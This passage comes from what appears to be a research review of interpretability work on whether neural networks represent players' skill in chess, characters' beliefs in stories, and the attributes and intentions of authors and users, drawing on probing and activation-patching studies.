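Karvonen's probe was trained with White's rating as the label, but this does not establish that the network represents White's skill, because online platforms usually pair players of similar strength. A probe with perfect information about Black's rating and none about White could classify White as strong whenever Black was rated above 1800. It would still put White in the right group in every game where the two ratings were within 250 points of each other. A probe that detected only one overall skill level for the game would do just as well.

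If opponents in the training games are nearly always well matched, one shared skill estimate predicts both players' moves almost as well as two separate estimates would, so training does little to favor keeping two.

The steering experiments also leave the question open. Karvonen added the vector at every character of the text, during both White's and Black's moves, and in the randomised games both sides had opened badly.

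Omori and Tadepalli ran into the same problem with their rating estimator. They kept each player's rating out of the input so that the network could not copy it as an estimate for the opponent. Even so, in one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network's final estimates were 1459 and 1460, nearly identical and both well over a thousand points too low. This one game was chosen as an example of failure, and such strong players were rare in the training data. In another game, White blundered a knight and the network lowered White's estimate from 1255 to 1241. The network was rating the game as a whole if Black's estimate also fell, and each player separately if it didn't change.

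Mismatched opponents would settle the matter. A researcher would collect equal numbers of games for all four pairings of strong and weak players, so that White's rating carries no information about Black's, and train one probe for each side. The network's possible representations then predict different readings in a game between a strong White and a weak Black:

| What the network represents | Probe for White | Probe for Black |
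|---|---|---|
| Each player's skill | strong | weak |
| One level for the whole game | middling | middling |
| The skill of whoever moves next | strong on White's turns only | weak on Black's turns only |

The last row requires training each probe on one player's turns and applying it unchanged to the other player's. In Othello-GPT, the "mine" and "yours" labels swap at every move, and skill estimates might swap too.

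In mismatched games, the stronger player soon wins material, so a probe could identify that player from the board representation alone, much as Baldwin's control probe identified the preferred corner in Othello. The comparison should therefore use positions that are still roughly level. An intervention would complete the test. Adding the direction for White's skill should improve the predicted moves for White without changing those for Black.

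Part of this experiment could use an existing model. Karvonen trained one network on 5 million games in which Stockfish played both sides, always at full strength as White and at strengths from about 1300 to 3200 Elo as Black. Because White's strength is constant, a probe could not use it to predict Black's. The probe might still rely on the overall quality of play in the game, which would be lower when Black is weaker.

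### Simulating a weak player in Maia-2

Maia-2 takes the ratings of both players as inputs, so there is no doubt that it has the information. *Maia-2* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes how they enter the calculation. The model has a learned vector for each rating band, and it uses the vectors for the player to move (*e_a*) and the opponent (*e_o*) to adjust the queries in attention:

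Q = Q_position + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end and *W* is a learned matrix. The ratings therefore affect how attention weights information about the position. By design, the first slot holds the rating of the player to move and the second holds the opponent's, so White's rating switches slots after each move.

Jiao and colleagues used this model to study why a simulated novice plays badly. Their concept probes stayed about 96% accurate at every rating. This suggests that a low rating reduces how much features of the board, such as a threat to a knight, influence the move, rather than making the network represent them less fully.

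Using a separate probe for each rating could have hidden changes in how the network encodes the concepts, so the researchers applied probes trained at the highest rating to activations from the lowest. Accuracy was still about 93%, so the encoding changes only slightly with the rating.

Retraining the output layers on activations from every rating raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the researchers retrained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, with none from a simulated novice.

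Despite the 82.8%, the experiment does not show that one general adjustment would turn the simulated novice into an expert. Each layer trained only on positions where the best move dealt with one particular concept and the novice's move did not. A layer trained for threats to a piece on d4 can therefore rely on the best move having something to do with d4, a hint an actual player does not get. On positions chosen for other concepts, these layers did worse than the original model in every band above the lowest.

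In a different intervention, the researchers amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the output layer. This raised the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. The concept probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the moves improved without much change in how well the network represented the board.

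Simulating a weak player thus changed how Maia-2 used its information about the board, with no sign of a separate, poorer representation. The network's design makes this less surprising. The layers that first process the board never receive the ratings, which enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow. Each block adds to the residual stream, so the earlier information tends to survive. The concepts are also simple facts about the current position. Jiao and colleagues did not test planning several moves ahead, where weak and strong players may differ more.

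The probes tested only for threats that were actually on the board. The network could also represent which threats a novice would notice, but detecting that would require a probe trained on what players of a given rating tend to miss.

The later model Maia-3 gives a better idea of where a rating takes effect. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the heads that mattered, weighted by the size of their effect, is

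depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating. As the rating rose, two later heads became four to eight times as influential, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of the two attends to squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces.

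The shift also occurred for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in good moves does not explain it. The result fits Jiao and colleagues' account, in which the network keeps the same components and changes how much each contributes. It also supports their warning that the network may not normally adapt to a rating in the output layer, where they made their repair.

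These results don't show whose skill the network represents. Jiao and colleagues always set the two players' ratings to the same value. Varying the ratings independently would be easy in Maia-2 and would show how much the opponent's rating affects the predicted move.

### The opponent's reply

A chess player also has to consider what the opponent will do next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, does this without the search that normally accompanies it. They used puzzles with a forced line of play: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

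Leela's network has a separate residual stream for each square. Researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position where the first move was no longer best. Doing this at layer 10 on the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The network evidently uses information about the player's future move.

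The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect in the 17% of puzzles where it differs from the square of the first move. In the other 83%, the two squares are the same, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, so their effects can't be separated.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles and found the same thing for the opponent's second reply. Yet linear probes could read the squares of both replies with high accuracy. Probes on an untrained network also did fairly well on the first reply, so some of that accuracy came from the positions themselves. Nobody has shown that the network uses the information these probes decode about the opponent's reply.

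Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the opponent's replies were mostly obvious, because they kept only puzzles where a much smaller network gave the reply a probability of at least 50%. Second, the intervention may not suit an opponent's moves. If it erases the opponent's best reply, the player's first move looks no worse, and perhaps better, so there is no reason to expect the log odds to fall. A fairer test would be to copy in activations from a position where the opponent has a stronger reply, which should make the first move less attractive.

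Even a clear positive result would reveal little about whether Leela's network represents the opponent as an individual. The network learned from Leela's own searches, which look for the best reply regardless of who the opponent is. Maia-2 would be a better model to probe because it takes the opponent's rating as an input. If Maia-2 represents the opponent's reply, lowering that rating should change the represented reply to one that a weaker player would choose.

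## Characters' beliefs in language models

Players in chess and Othello can see the whole board, but a character in a story may be wrong about the facts. To predict what that character will say or do next, a language model has to keep the character's belief apart from what is true in the story. Psychologists study the same ability in children with the *false-belief task*. Here is a story of this kind, shortened from BigToM, a set of test questions for language models:

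*Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While Noor is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor does not see this happen.*

In the false-belief version, Noor doesn't see the oat milk in the pitcher being swapped for almond milk, so the right answer to "What does Noor believe the pitcher contains?" is oat milk. In the true-belief version, she sees the swap, and the right answer is almond milk. Getting one version right means little on its own, because a model that always names the actual contents passes every true-belief story, and one that always names the original contents passes every false-belief story. Researchers therefore also count how often a model gets both versions right.

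The pairing also helps with probing. In the false-belief version, Noor's belief differs from reality, so a test can show which of the two a probe picks up. When she sees the swap, her belief matches reality and a probe for one may pick up the other, just as a probe for White's skill may pick up Black's when the players are evenly matched.

### Probing for what Noor believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, and followed each story with a statement about the pitcher. They trained linear probes on the output of every attention head at the last position of the text. One set of probes classified whether the statement was true in reality, and another whether it was true according to the protagonist.

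| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in reality | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

Probes accurately predicted the true state of the world from many attention heads, in all but the first layers. Probes for the protagonist's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but their accuracy exceeded 80% on a few heads in the middle layers.

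The table explains why the belief is harder to read. Let *o* be +1 if the statement is true in reality and −1 if it is false, let *s* be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not, and let *p* be +1 if the statement is true for Noor and −1 otherwise. Then

p = os

This is the same kind of product as disc colour in Othello. If a head carries only *o* and *s*, as separate directions, a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. A score above 80% suggests that some heads carry the combination itself. But the margin is small, and selecting the best few heads out of about a thousand inflates their scores somewhat.

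Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by shifting the activations of the most informative attention heads along a chosen direction while the model answered questions about other stories.

| Direction added | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| true for the protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
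| false in reality | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| true for the protagonist and false in reality | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The combined direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.66. It also lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because the model gave more invalid answers. The direction for the protagonist's belief had almost no effect by itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about reality may overpower it.

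A simpler possibility is that pushing the model towards the combined direction makes it answer as if Noor had missed the swap, which would improve its answers on false-belief stories and worsen them on true-belief ones. The direction comes from a probe that sorts examples into all four rows of the table. The probe needs only *o* and *s* to do this, because each row is a different combination of them. "True for Noor and false in reality" is the row where the statement is false and Noor missed the swap.

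The second model in the study, DeepSeek-7B, fits this explanation well. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74 and its true-belief accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.63, while the share of pairs it got fully right barely changed (0.37 to 0.38). Mistral's share did rise, so a shift towards one answer cannot fully explain its results. A fairer test would be to train a probe for whether a character saw an event, using stories that raise no question of belief, and check whether adding the probe's direction has the same effect.

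Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed the residual streams of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families on stories from the same collection. Probes could decode reality almost from the first layers, and reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. This ease is suspicious because the coworker's swap makes the milk mentioned later the true one, so a probe may only be detecting whether the statement matches the latest change in the story.

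The protagonist's belief became readable only in the middle layers. Probes scored about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised the score by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in Llama-2-70B. Other researchers have since read characters' beliefs from models that process video as well as text.

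Bortoletto and colleagues' probes stayed at chance when trained on shuffled labels, but this is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's fixed random labels. Their changes to the prompt are more informative. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the accuracy of the belief probes, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy also tended to fall when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, even though this should have removed an ambiguity. Only stating the protagonist's initial belief explicitly raised accuracy. Probes for what was actually true in the story stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher under all of these changes.

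Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, steering raised accuracy from 84% to 97% on true-belief questions and from 56% to 94% on false-belief questions. The share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 47% to 91%. Because accuracy rose on both kinds of question, the vector did more than make the model answer as if the character had seen nothing. But the vector was the same every time, like Karvonen's skill vector in chess, so it presumably made the model use information it already had.

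### Lookbacks

BigToM questions ask about a single protagonist, so these probes cannot show whether a model keeps one character's beliefs apart from another's. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote stories with two characters and traced how a model gets from the story to the answer. Moved to Noor's café, one of their stories would go like this:

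*Noor fills an opaque pitcher with milk. Then Ben fills an opaque cup with coffee.*

Under the prompt's rules, characters know only what they did or saw, and the model should answer "unknown" otherwise. Noor therefore believes that the pitcher contains milk and has no belief about the cup. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. The results therefore help explain how the model succeeds on these stories but don't measure how often it fails on others.

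The central idea is a *lookback*, in which the model copies one label to two places. One copy sits beside information that may be needed later, and the other sits at the position where that information is needed. The earlier copy shapes a key and the later copy shapes a matching query, so attention retrieves the information beside the earlier copy.

The labels record order of appearance. Noor is the first character, the pitcher is the first object and milk is the first drink, while Ben, the cup and coffee are second. A label is enough to find the item it refers to, though it contains no other information about that item.

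When asked about Noor and the pitcher, the model performs two lookbacks. In the *binding lookback*, it uses the labels "first character" and "first object" to find the word "milk", where copies of both labels are stored, and retrieves the label "first drink". In the *answer lookback*, it uses "first drink" to find the same word again and retrieves the drink itself.

| Layers | Position in the text | What the vector carries |
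|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | names and objects in the story | their order labels |
| 33–38 | each drink | the labels of its character and object, and its own order label |
| 34–52 | end of the prompt | the order label of the drink in question |
| 56 onwards | end of the prompt | the drink itself |

The researchers found evidence that the model fetches a label, such as "first drink", before it fetches the drink itself. In one story, the answer to a question about Ben and the cup is "coffee", the second drink, and the first drink is milk. In another story, Ben comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the second story's run into the first's. If the vector carried the drink, the answer would change to "tea". If it carried only the label "first drink", the model would look up the first drink in the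 original story and answer "milk", which is wrong for both stories. The model answered "milk" when they copied layers 34 to 52. From layer 56 onwards, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the order of a story's two sentences and swapped vectors between the two versions, giving each drink the vector of the same drink in the other version. This changed the drinks' order labels but not the drinks themselves. At layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model answer with the other character's drink. Swapping the vectors at the names and objects had the same effect at layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label changed together and still matched.

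These swaps are good evidence that the model uses the swapped information. Prakash and colleagues swapped both the whole vector and a smaller part they had searched for, and both swaps worked, so the evidence does not depend on the kind of search that can find a dormant pathway. They also found the mechanism in two other models.

The stories are limited because no character has a false belief. Each one either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The two lookbacks would work equally well for the question "What did Noor put in the pitcher?", which is not about beliefs. By themselves, they show how the model links a character, an object and a drink, which is necessary for tracking beliefs but not specific to it. Prakash and colleagues partly address this by finding the mechanism in BigToM stories too.

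Their third mechanism is closer to belief, because it depends on who can see what. If the story adds that Noor can observe Ben's actions, she should also believe that the cup contains coffee. The researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which that character cannot, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations at the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, only copying both worked.

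Prakash and colleagues call this the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a label for "Noor can see Ben" in the visibility sentence and copies it to the later text. In the middle layers, changing only one of the two copies breaks the match. The results are consistent with the lookback retrieving the observed character's order label, here Ben's, but the researchers could not confirm this with only two characters.

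### One slot for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied stories in which belief and reality conflict. The stories were about the colour of objects such as a cup, with one sentence for the belief and one for the reality, in random order. A version for Noor would be "Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In reality it contains almond milk."

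A model could handle the conflict by storing "oat milk" with a tag that marks it as a belief, or it could store both milks in the same neutral form and use the question to choose which one to retrieve. Steele and colleagues conclude that models do the second. In their terms, a *value slot* holds the colour, and a *router* at the question selects between belief and reality.

They used distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the model's activations. Copying the activations along these directions from another story changed the model's answer about a character's belief to the colour in that story. When they used the same directions on questions about reality, the effect was 89% to 95% as large as on the belief questions used to choose them, although their results table gives 87% for one model, OLMo-2-7B. Random directions had almost no effect. The result held at five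 depths of one network, and with materials in place of colours. So the directions encode the colour, but not whether it is believed or real.

The same slot also holds beliefs that the model has to work out. Steele and colleagues compared an *asserted* belief, where the text gives the colour ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), with a *derived* belief, where the colour depends on which of two painters the character saw. In models without instruction training, directions found on one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. In one instruction-tuned model, the figure was 47% for transfer one way and 89% for transfer the other way. Changing whom the character saw changed the derived belief in about 99% of cases and almost never changed an asserted one. Deriving a belief therefore takes an extra step, which Steele and colleagues identify with the lookback that Prakash and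 colleagues found, but the result has the same form as an asserted belief.

To test the router, the researchers took activations from a sentence about another object in another colour, such as a belief that a hat is green, and copied part of them into the last position of a question about the cup. The model would answer "green" if this transferred the colour, but would give the colour the character believed the cup to be if it transferred only the fact that the sentence was about a belief. The answer switched between the cup's believed and real colours every time, and was never the other object's colour.

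The router for belief and the router for reality are largely separate. Using the wrong one had less than 30% of the normal effect, a limit the researchers set before testing the Mistral and OLMo models.

The routers also came from distributed alignment search, so they could be dormant pathways that the models don't normally use. The switching result therefore matters less than a control in which Steele and colleagues removed the router directions during ordinary processing, with nothing copied in. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut accuracy from 96% to zero on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In one instruction-tuned model, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". One check failed in the Qwen models, where adding the belief signal to a question that was already about a belief sometimes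 disrupted the answer, when it should have changed nothing.

The case for an untagged slot is weaker than the case for the router, because the paper describes the swap as happening "at the answer token" in one place and at the "value token", the word for the colour, elsewhere. A shared slot would be a much stronger finding at the colour words in the story than at the answer, where it is hardly surprising because a model about to produce "blue" needs the same output whichever question came before.

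Even there, a probe could identify with 100% accuracy whether a colour word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Steele and colleagues point out that this information is absent from the directions that set the colour. It may still be useful if the router works like the later half of a lookback, which needs something at the colour word to match, such as a mark for "belief" or "reality". The search would miss such a mark because it covers only directions that bring in a new colour. Steele and colleagues think the router may be part of a lookback, but they have not tested how attention uses it.

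### Stored with the character or rebuilt for the question

The evidence suggests that a model leaves the facts where they are in the text and assembles Noor's belief when it needs it to answer a question, rather than keeping a record for her and updating it after every sentence. In the lookback account, the drink and its labels stay at the word for the drink, and the model looks them up from the end of the prompt. The sentence about visibility also takes effect through a lookup from the question, rather than through an update to Noor's record when the model first processes that sentence. Steele and colleagues likewise conclude that the model reads the value again from the text when answering a question about it. Language models seem to do something similar with emotions, retrieving a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again.

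The probing studies don't contradict this. Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. read activations at the end of a statement about the pitcher, where it was useful for the model to compute how Noor would judge that statement. Their results do not show that the model already represented the belief at Noor's name earlier in the story.

The model could still store a copy of Noor's belief in addition to looking it up. To test for this, a researcher could add several sentences about Noor between the swap and the question, then block attention so that the question's tokens could attend only to the later mentions of her name. If the model still answered correctly, its representations of those mentions would have to encode her belief.

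The order labels nearly pass the test of being tied to one individual. The label "first character" links Noor in the question to Noor in the story, and changing the label makes the model answer with another character's drink. But each character acts only once, so the label might instead mark the role of acting in the first sentence. A story in which Noor acts first and third, with Ben in between, would distinguish a label for the individual from a label for the role.

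The slot results do not rule out separating belief from reality. If the two share a format but are represented at different words in the text, a researcher could change Noor's belief by editing the activations at one word and leaving those at the other alone. The belief would then be separable by its position in the text rather than by having its own directions.

### Standards for calling a state a belief

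Even if a model keeps track of "oat milk" for Noor, its internal state may not represent a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. The standards were written for a model's own beliefs about the world, so they need some adjustment to apply to a character's beliefs.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right on questions where the model should know the answer. This standard is weak on its own because, in most test sets, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

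*Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a model believes that Paris is in France, the same measurement should show that it rejects "Paris is not in France". But many things besides a model's own beliefs are coherent, including what most people in some group believe. Noor's beliefs could also be coherent, so coherence can't be used to distinguish them from the model's.

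*Uniformity* requires that one way of reading the state work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that representations of truth don't meet this requirement, since the best direction for reading truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. *Use* requires the model to use the state as one would use a belief. This is harder to check in a language model than in a model of Othello, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but say quite different things.

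A representation of a character's belief should be judged against what the character could reasonably conclude from what she saw, rather than against what is true in the story. Noor's belief about the pitcher is false, so a good representation of it should be false in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein considered reasonableness as a standard for a model's own beliefs but rejected it as too hard to test, since nobody can say what a system should conclude from most of the internet. It is easy to say what a character should conclude in a four-sentence story.

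| Standard | Applied to Noor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | matches what she could conclude from what she saw | above 80% for the best heads in Mistral-7B; lower after small changes to the prompt |
| Coherence | if she believes it is oat milk, she rejects "it is not oat milk" | the experiments above did not test negations |
| Uniformity | one reading method works across subjects and tasks | partial: the slot carries over from belief to reality and works for materials |
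| Use | changing the state changes what the model predicts about her | strong for order labels and the router; unclear for Zhu and colleagues' belief direction |

The gap in the second row would be easy to fill. In Noor's story, "oat milk" is the original contents and "almond milk" is the replacement, so a probe could score well by matching each milk to an event. Adding the statement "The pitcher does not contain oat milk" would reverse the correct answer while still naming the same milk.

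Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss stability over time, without making it a requirement. People's beliefs mostly persist from one moment to the next and change for a reason. For Noor, a test would follow one belief through a longer story and check that it changes only when she looks into the pitcher. Researchers at Anthropic have since run related tests on models' own beliefs. They trained false facts into a model and checked whether the facts carried over to related contexts, withstood pressure and resembled genuine knowledge in the activations. Implausible facts were brittle, and the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

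### The objection from small changes

Many researchers doubt that success on false-belief stories shows much. Tomer Ullman in 2023, and Natalie Shapira and colleagues in 2024, found that trivial changes to the stories could make models perform much worse. They concluded that the models were relying on shortcuts, such as familiar story templates. If so, a probe trained on those stories may also have learned a shortcut.

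To address this objection, Steele and colleagues mentioned two colours in their stories, so that a model could not pass by copying the only one, and randomised the order, so that it could not pass by repeating the latest. A difference in accuracy between the two orders shows reliance on position. In a test of selective visibility, one model with 3 billion parameters scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed in either order, and larger commercial models made no errors.

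The weakness reappeared with harder stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on questions about what one character thinks another believes when the stories concerned what was true of an object. When the object changed location instead, the model scored only 57% to 65% and chose answers mostly by position. Other models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and models with 70 billion parameters or more, passed both versions. The objection is therefore right about some models and tasks, but it doesn't explain all of the successes.

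Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, took a different approach and followed the ability through training. They tested saved copies of the Olmo2 and Pythia models from successive points in training, using 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or does not. Half the passages ended with what the second character "thinks", and half with where that character looks. The score was the log odds of the two locations:

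log₂ (probability of the starting location / probability of the final location)

It should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when the character saw it.

Performance rose above chance only in the two larger Olmo2 models, and only late in training. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. Models generally learned to report plain facts about the scene, such as where the object was at the end, earlier and more accurately. One would expect this order if a model has to represent the situation before it can represent what someone has missed.

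The results also support the critics. Before further training, the larger Olmo2 models passed false-belief passages only when the word "thinks" appeared, and did worse than chance when the last sentence was about where the character looks. "Thinks" also made them more likely to give the old location when the character had seen the move. They seem partly to have learned that "thinks" signals a mistaken belief, as it often does in ordinary writing. Further training improved the largest model's performance on false-belief passages without "thinks".

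The most informative failure involves the character who moved the object and therefore always knows where it is. When Rivière and colleagues asked what this character believes, the largest Olmo2 model gave different probabilities depending on whether the other character had seen the move. In terms of the third test, the model did not fully tie the belief to the character who held it.

This limits how far the lookback account extends but doesn't refute it, since Prakash and colleagues studied larger models on simple stories that those models got right. It also suggests one way the process could fail. If a word such as "thinks" activates the belief router, and the router then favours the outdated location regardless of whose belief is at issue, the model would make both errors that Rivière and colleagues observed.

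Researchers could test this explanation because Steele and colleagues found their router in OLMo-2-7B, whose training checkpoints are available. If the explanation is right, the router should appear at about the same point in training as the influence of "thinks", and removing the router should reduce the errors about the character who moved the object.

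## Speakers' intentions and emotions in language models

Noor is a character in a text. A text's writer also has beliefs and aims, which affect what comes next even if the text never mentions them. Anthropic points out that continuing a story requires a model of its implicit author as well as its characters.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents it mentions. It also claims that these representations then affect the text a model predicts, much as a person's state of mind affects what that person writes. In terms of the four tests, the paper claims that the variables are decodable and used. Neither claim requires them to be tied to one individual or separable from the rest of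 the model's state.

Andreas describes how people produce text in three steps, based on a standard account of agency by the philosopher Michael Bratman. A writer has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms an intention *I* that suits both, and then produces an utterance *U*:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D),  I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

Here ~ means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. A language model trains only on *U*, so it has to infer anything else from *U*. Andreas also roughly distinguishes beliefs from desires. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire carries little about that but a lot about what the agent does.

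### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

To test whether a network could recover such variables from text alone, Andreas invented a small world of logical statements, such as "cats are mammals", and an encyclopedia about it. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, and each type writes a third of the articles. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, which carries a single state forward instead of using attention, on 10,000 articles with no information about their authors.

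The network learned to write like individual authors. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, a network that chose each statement independently would have mixed the sets in about 99.8% of articles.

A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. This is probably as good as any probe could do. If each token is one statement, an O-type author's first five statements all come from the A set with probability 1/32, and all from the B set with the same probability. Nobody could recognise those articles as O-type from the first five statements, and they make up 1/3 × 2/32, or about 2%, of all articles.

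Andreas also started the network from the average state for A-type articles, and it then produced A-type text 89% of the time. The state therefore affects the text as well as reflecting it.

The probe might only be detecting which sets of statements have appeared so far. Nothing else distinguishes authors in this world, since all A-type authors are identical and each article has only one author. The experiment shows that an ordinary prediction task can produce a variable for the type of author, but it cannot show whether a network would keep track of an individual author.

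### Earlier evidence from larger models

For larger models, Andreas relies on existing experiments. One found the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. This neuron also classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Andreas interprets it as representing an intention to express a certain attitude. But the wording of a review usually makes the writer's attitude obvious, so the neuron may only summarise the tone of the text so far. It could well give the same reading for a satisfied customer and for a paid reviewer who secretly hates the product.

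For beliefs, Andreas cites his 2021 study with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye. They probed two language models, BART and T5, at the words for objects in text adventure games and simple laboratory instructions. Linear probes recovered the objects' current states with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text implied but did not state. They then edited a beaker's representation to indicate that the beaker was empty, and the models never generated an instruction to pour from it.

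This is good evidence that the models track objects and use what they track, but weaker evidence that they represent an agent's beliefs. The texts report what the agent observes, so the agent's beliefs nearly always match the facts, as in true-belief stories.

The evidence that language models represent an author's desires comes only from prompting. On questions that people often answer wrongly, models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with a generic prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. This pattern would be expected if the models represent an author's desire to tell the truth, but the experiment did not test their activations for such a representation. Andreas accepts that all of these results concern only small parts of an agent's state.

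### Attributes of the user

What a chatbot infers about its user can change its answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found linear directions in the residual streams of several chatbots that correspond to these inferences. The group's 2024 prototype used linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot. A dashboard displayed the results and let users change them.

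To test whether the chatbots use this information, Chen and colleagues first measured how the user's attributes in the input affect the probe readings, and then how changing the internal representation affects the output. The representation affected the output in every model they tested. Researchers have not agreed on the best place to look for such representations. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations for Psychological Human-Centered NLP*, note that the part of the network used to represent an author varies widely between studies.

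A model can also be wrong about its user, so a probe trained on users' true attributes may not capture what the model has inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead measure the model's *revealed belief*. They add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where the user can renew a driving licence, and check what the reply assumes. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user lives there.

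One study trained a single decoder rather than a separate probe for each attribute. The decoder is a copy of the language model fine-tuned to answer questions in plain English about another copy's activations. On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. It also predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. The decoder therefore seems to read the model's own inference, even when that inference is wrong.

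Changing an attribute was harder than reading it. The researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder's output changed, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. This worked poorly with a decoder that read a single middle layer and much better with one that read every layer. A decoder that read keys and values also identified attributes well but gave little control over behaviour.

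Keys and values must still affect behaviour, because attention depends on them. The adjustments may have changed features that the decoder uses but the model mostly does not use.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama-3.2-3B's representation of the user's age changed at once when the conversation explicitly introduced a new user, and within one or two turns when the user changed without notice. The variable seems to describe whoever is currently the user rather than stay with one person, although after an unannounced change, the model may only be revising its estimate of the same person. Bringing the first user back would show whether the model had kept the earlier estimate.

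### What the user wants

A speaker's intention is closer to a goal than attributes such as age and nationality are, because it concerns an outcome the speaker is trying to bring about. Age and nationality may help predict what someone will ask, but two people who share both can want opposite things from the same message.

There is much less direct evidence for intentions. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work on what models infer about users dealt almost entirely with demographics. They studied what models assume a user is seeking, such as validation, emotional support or information. Language models scored about 12,500 prompts from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, seven of which were about what the user wanted. The researchers then trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict these scores.

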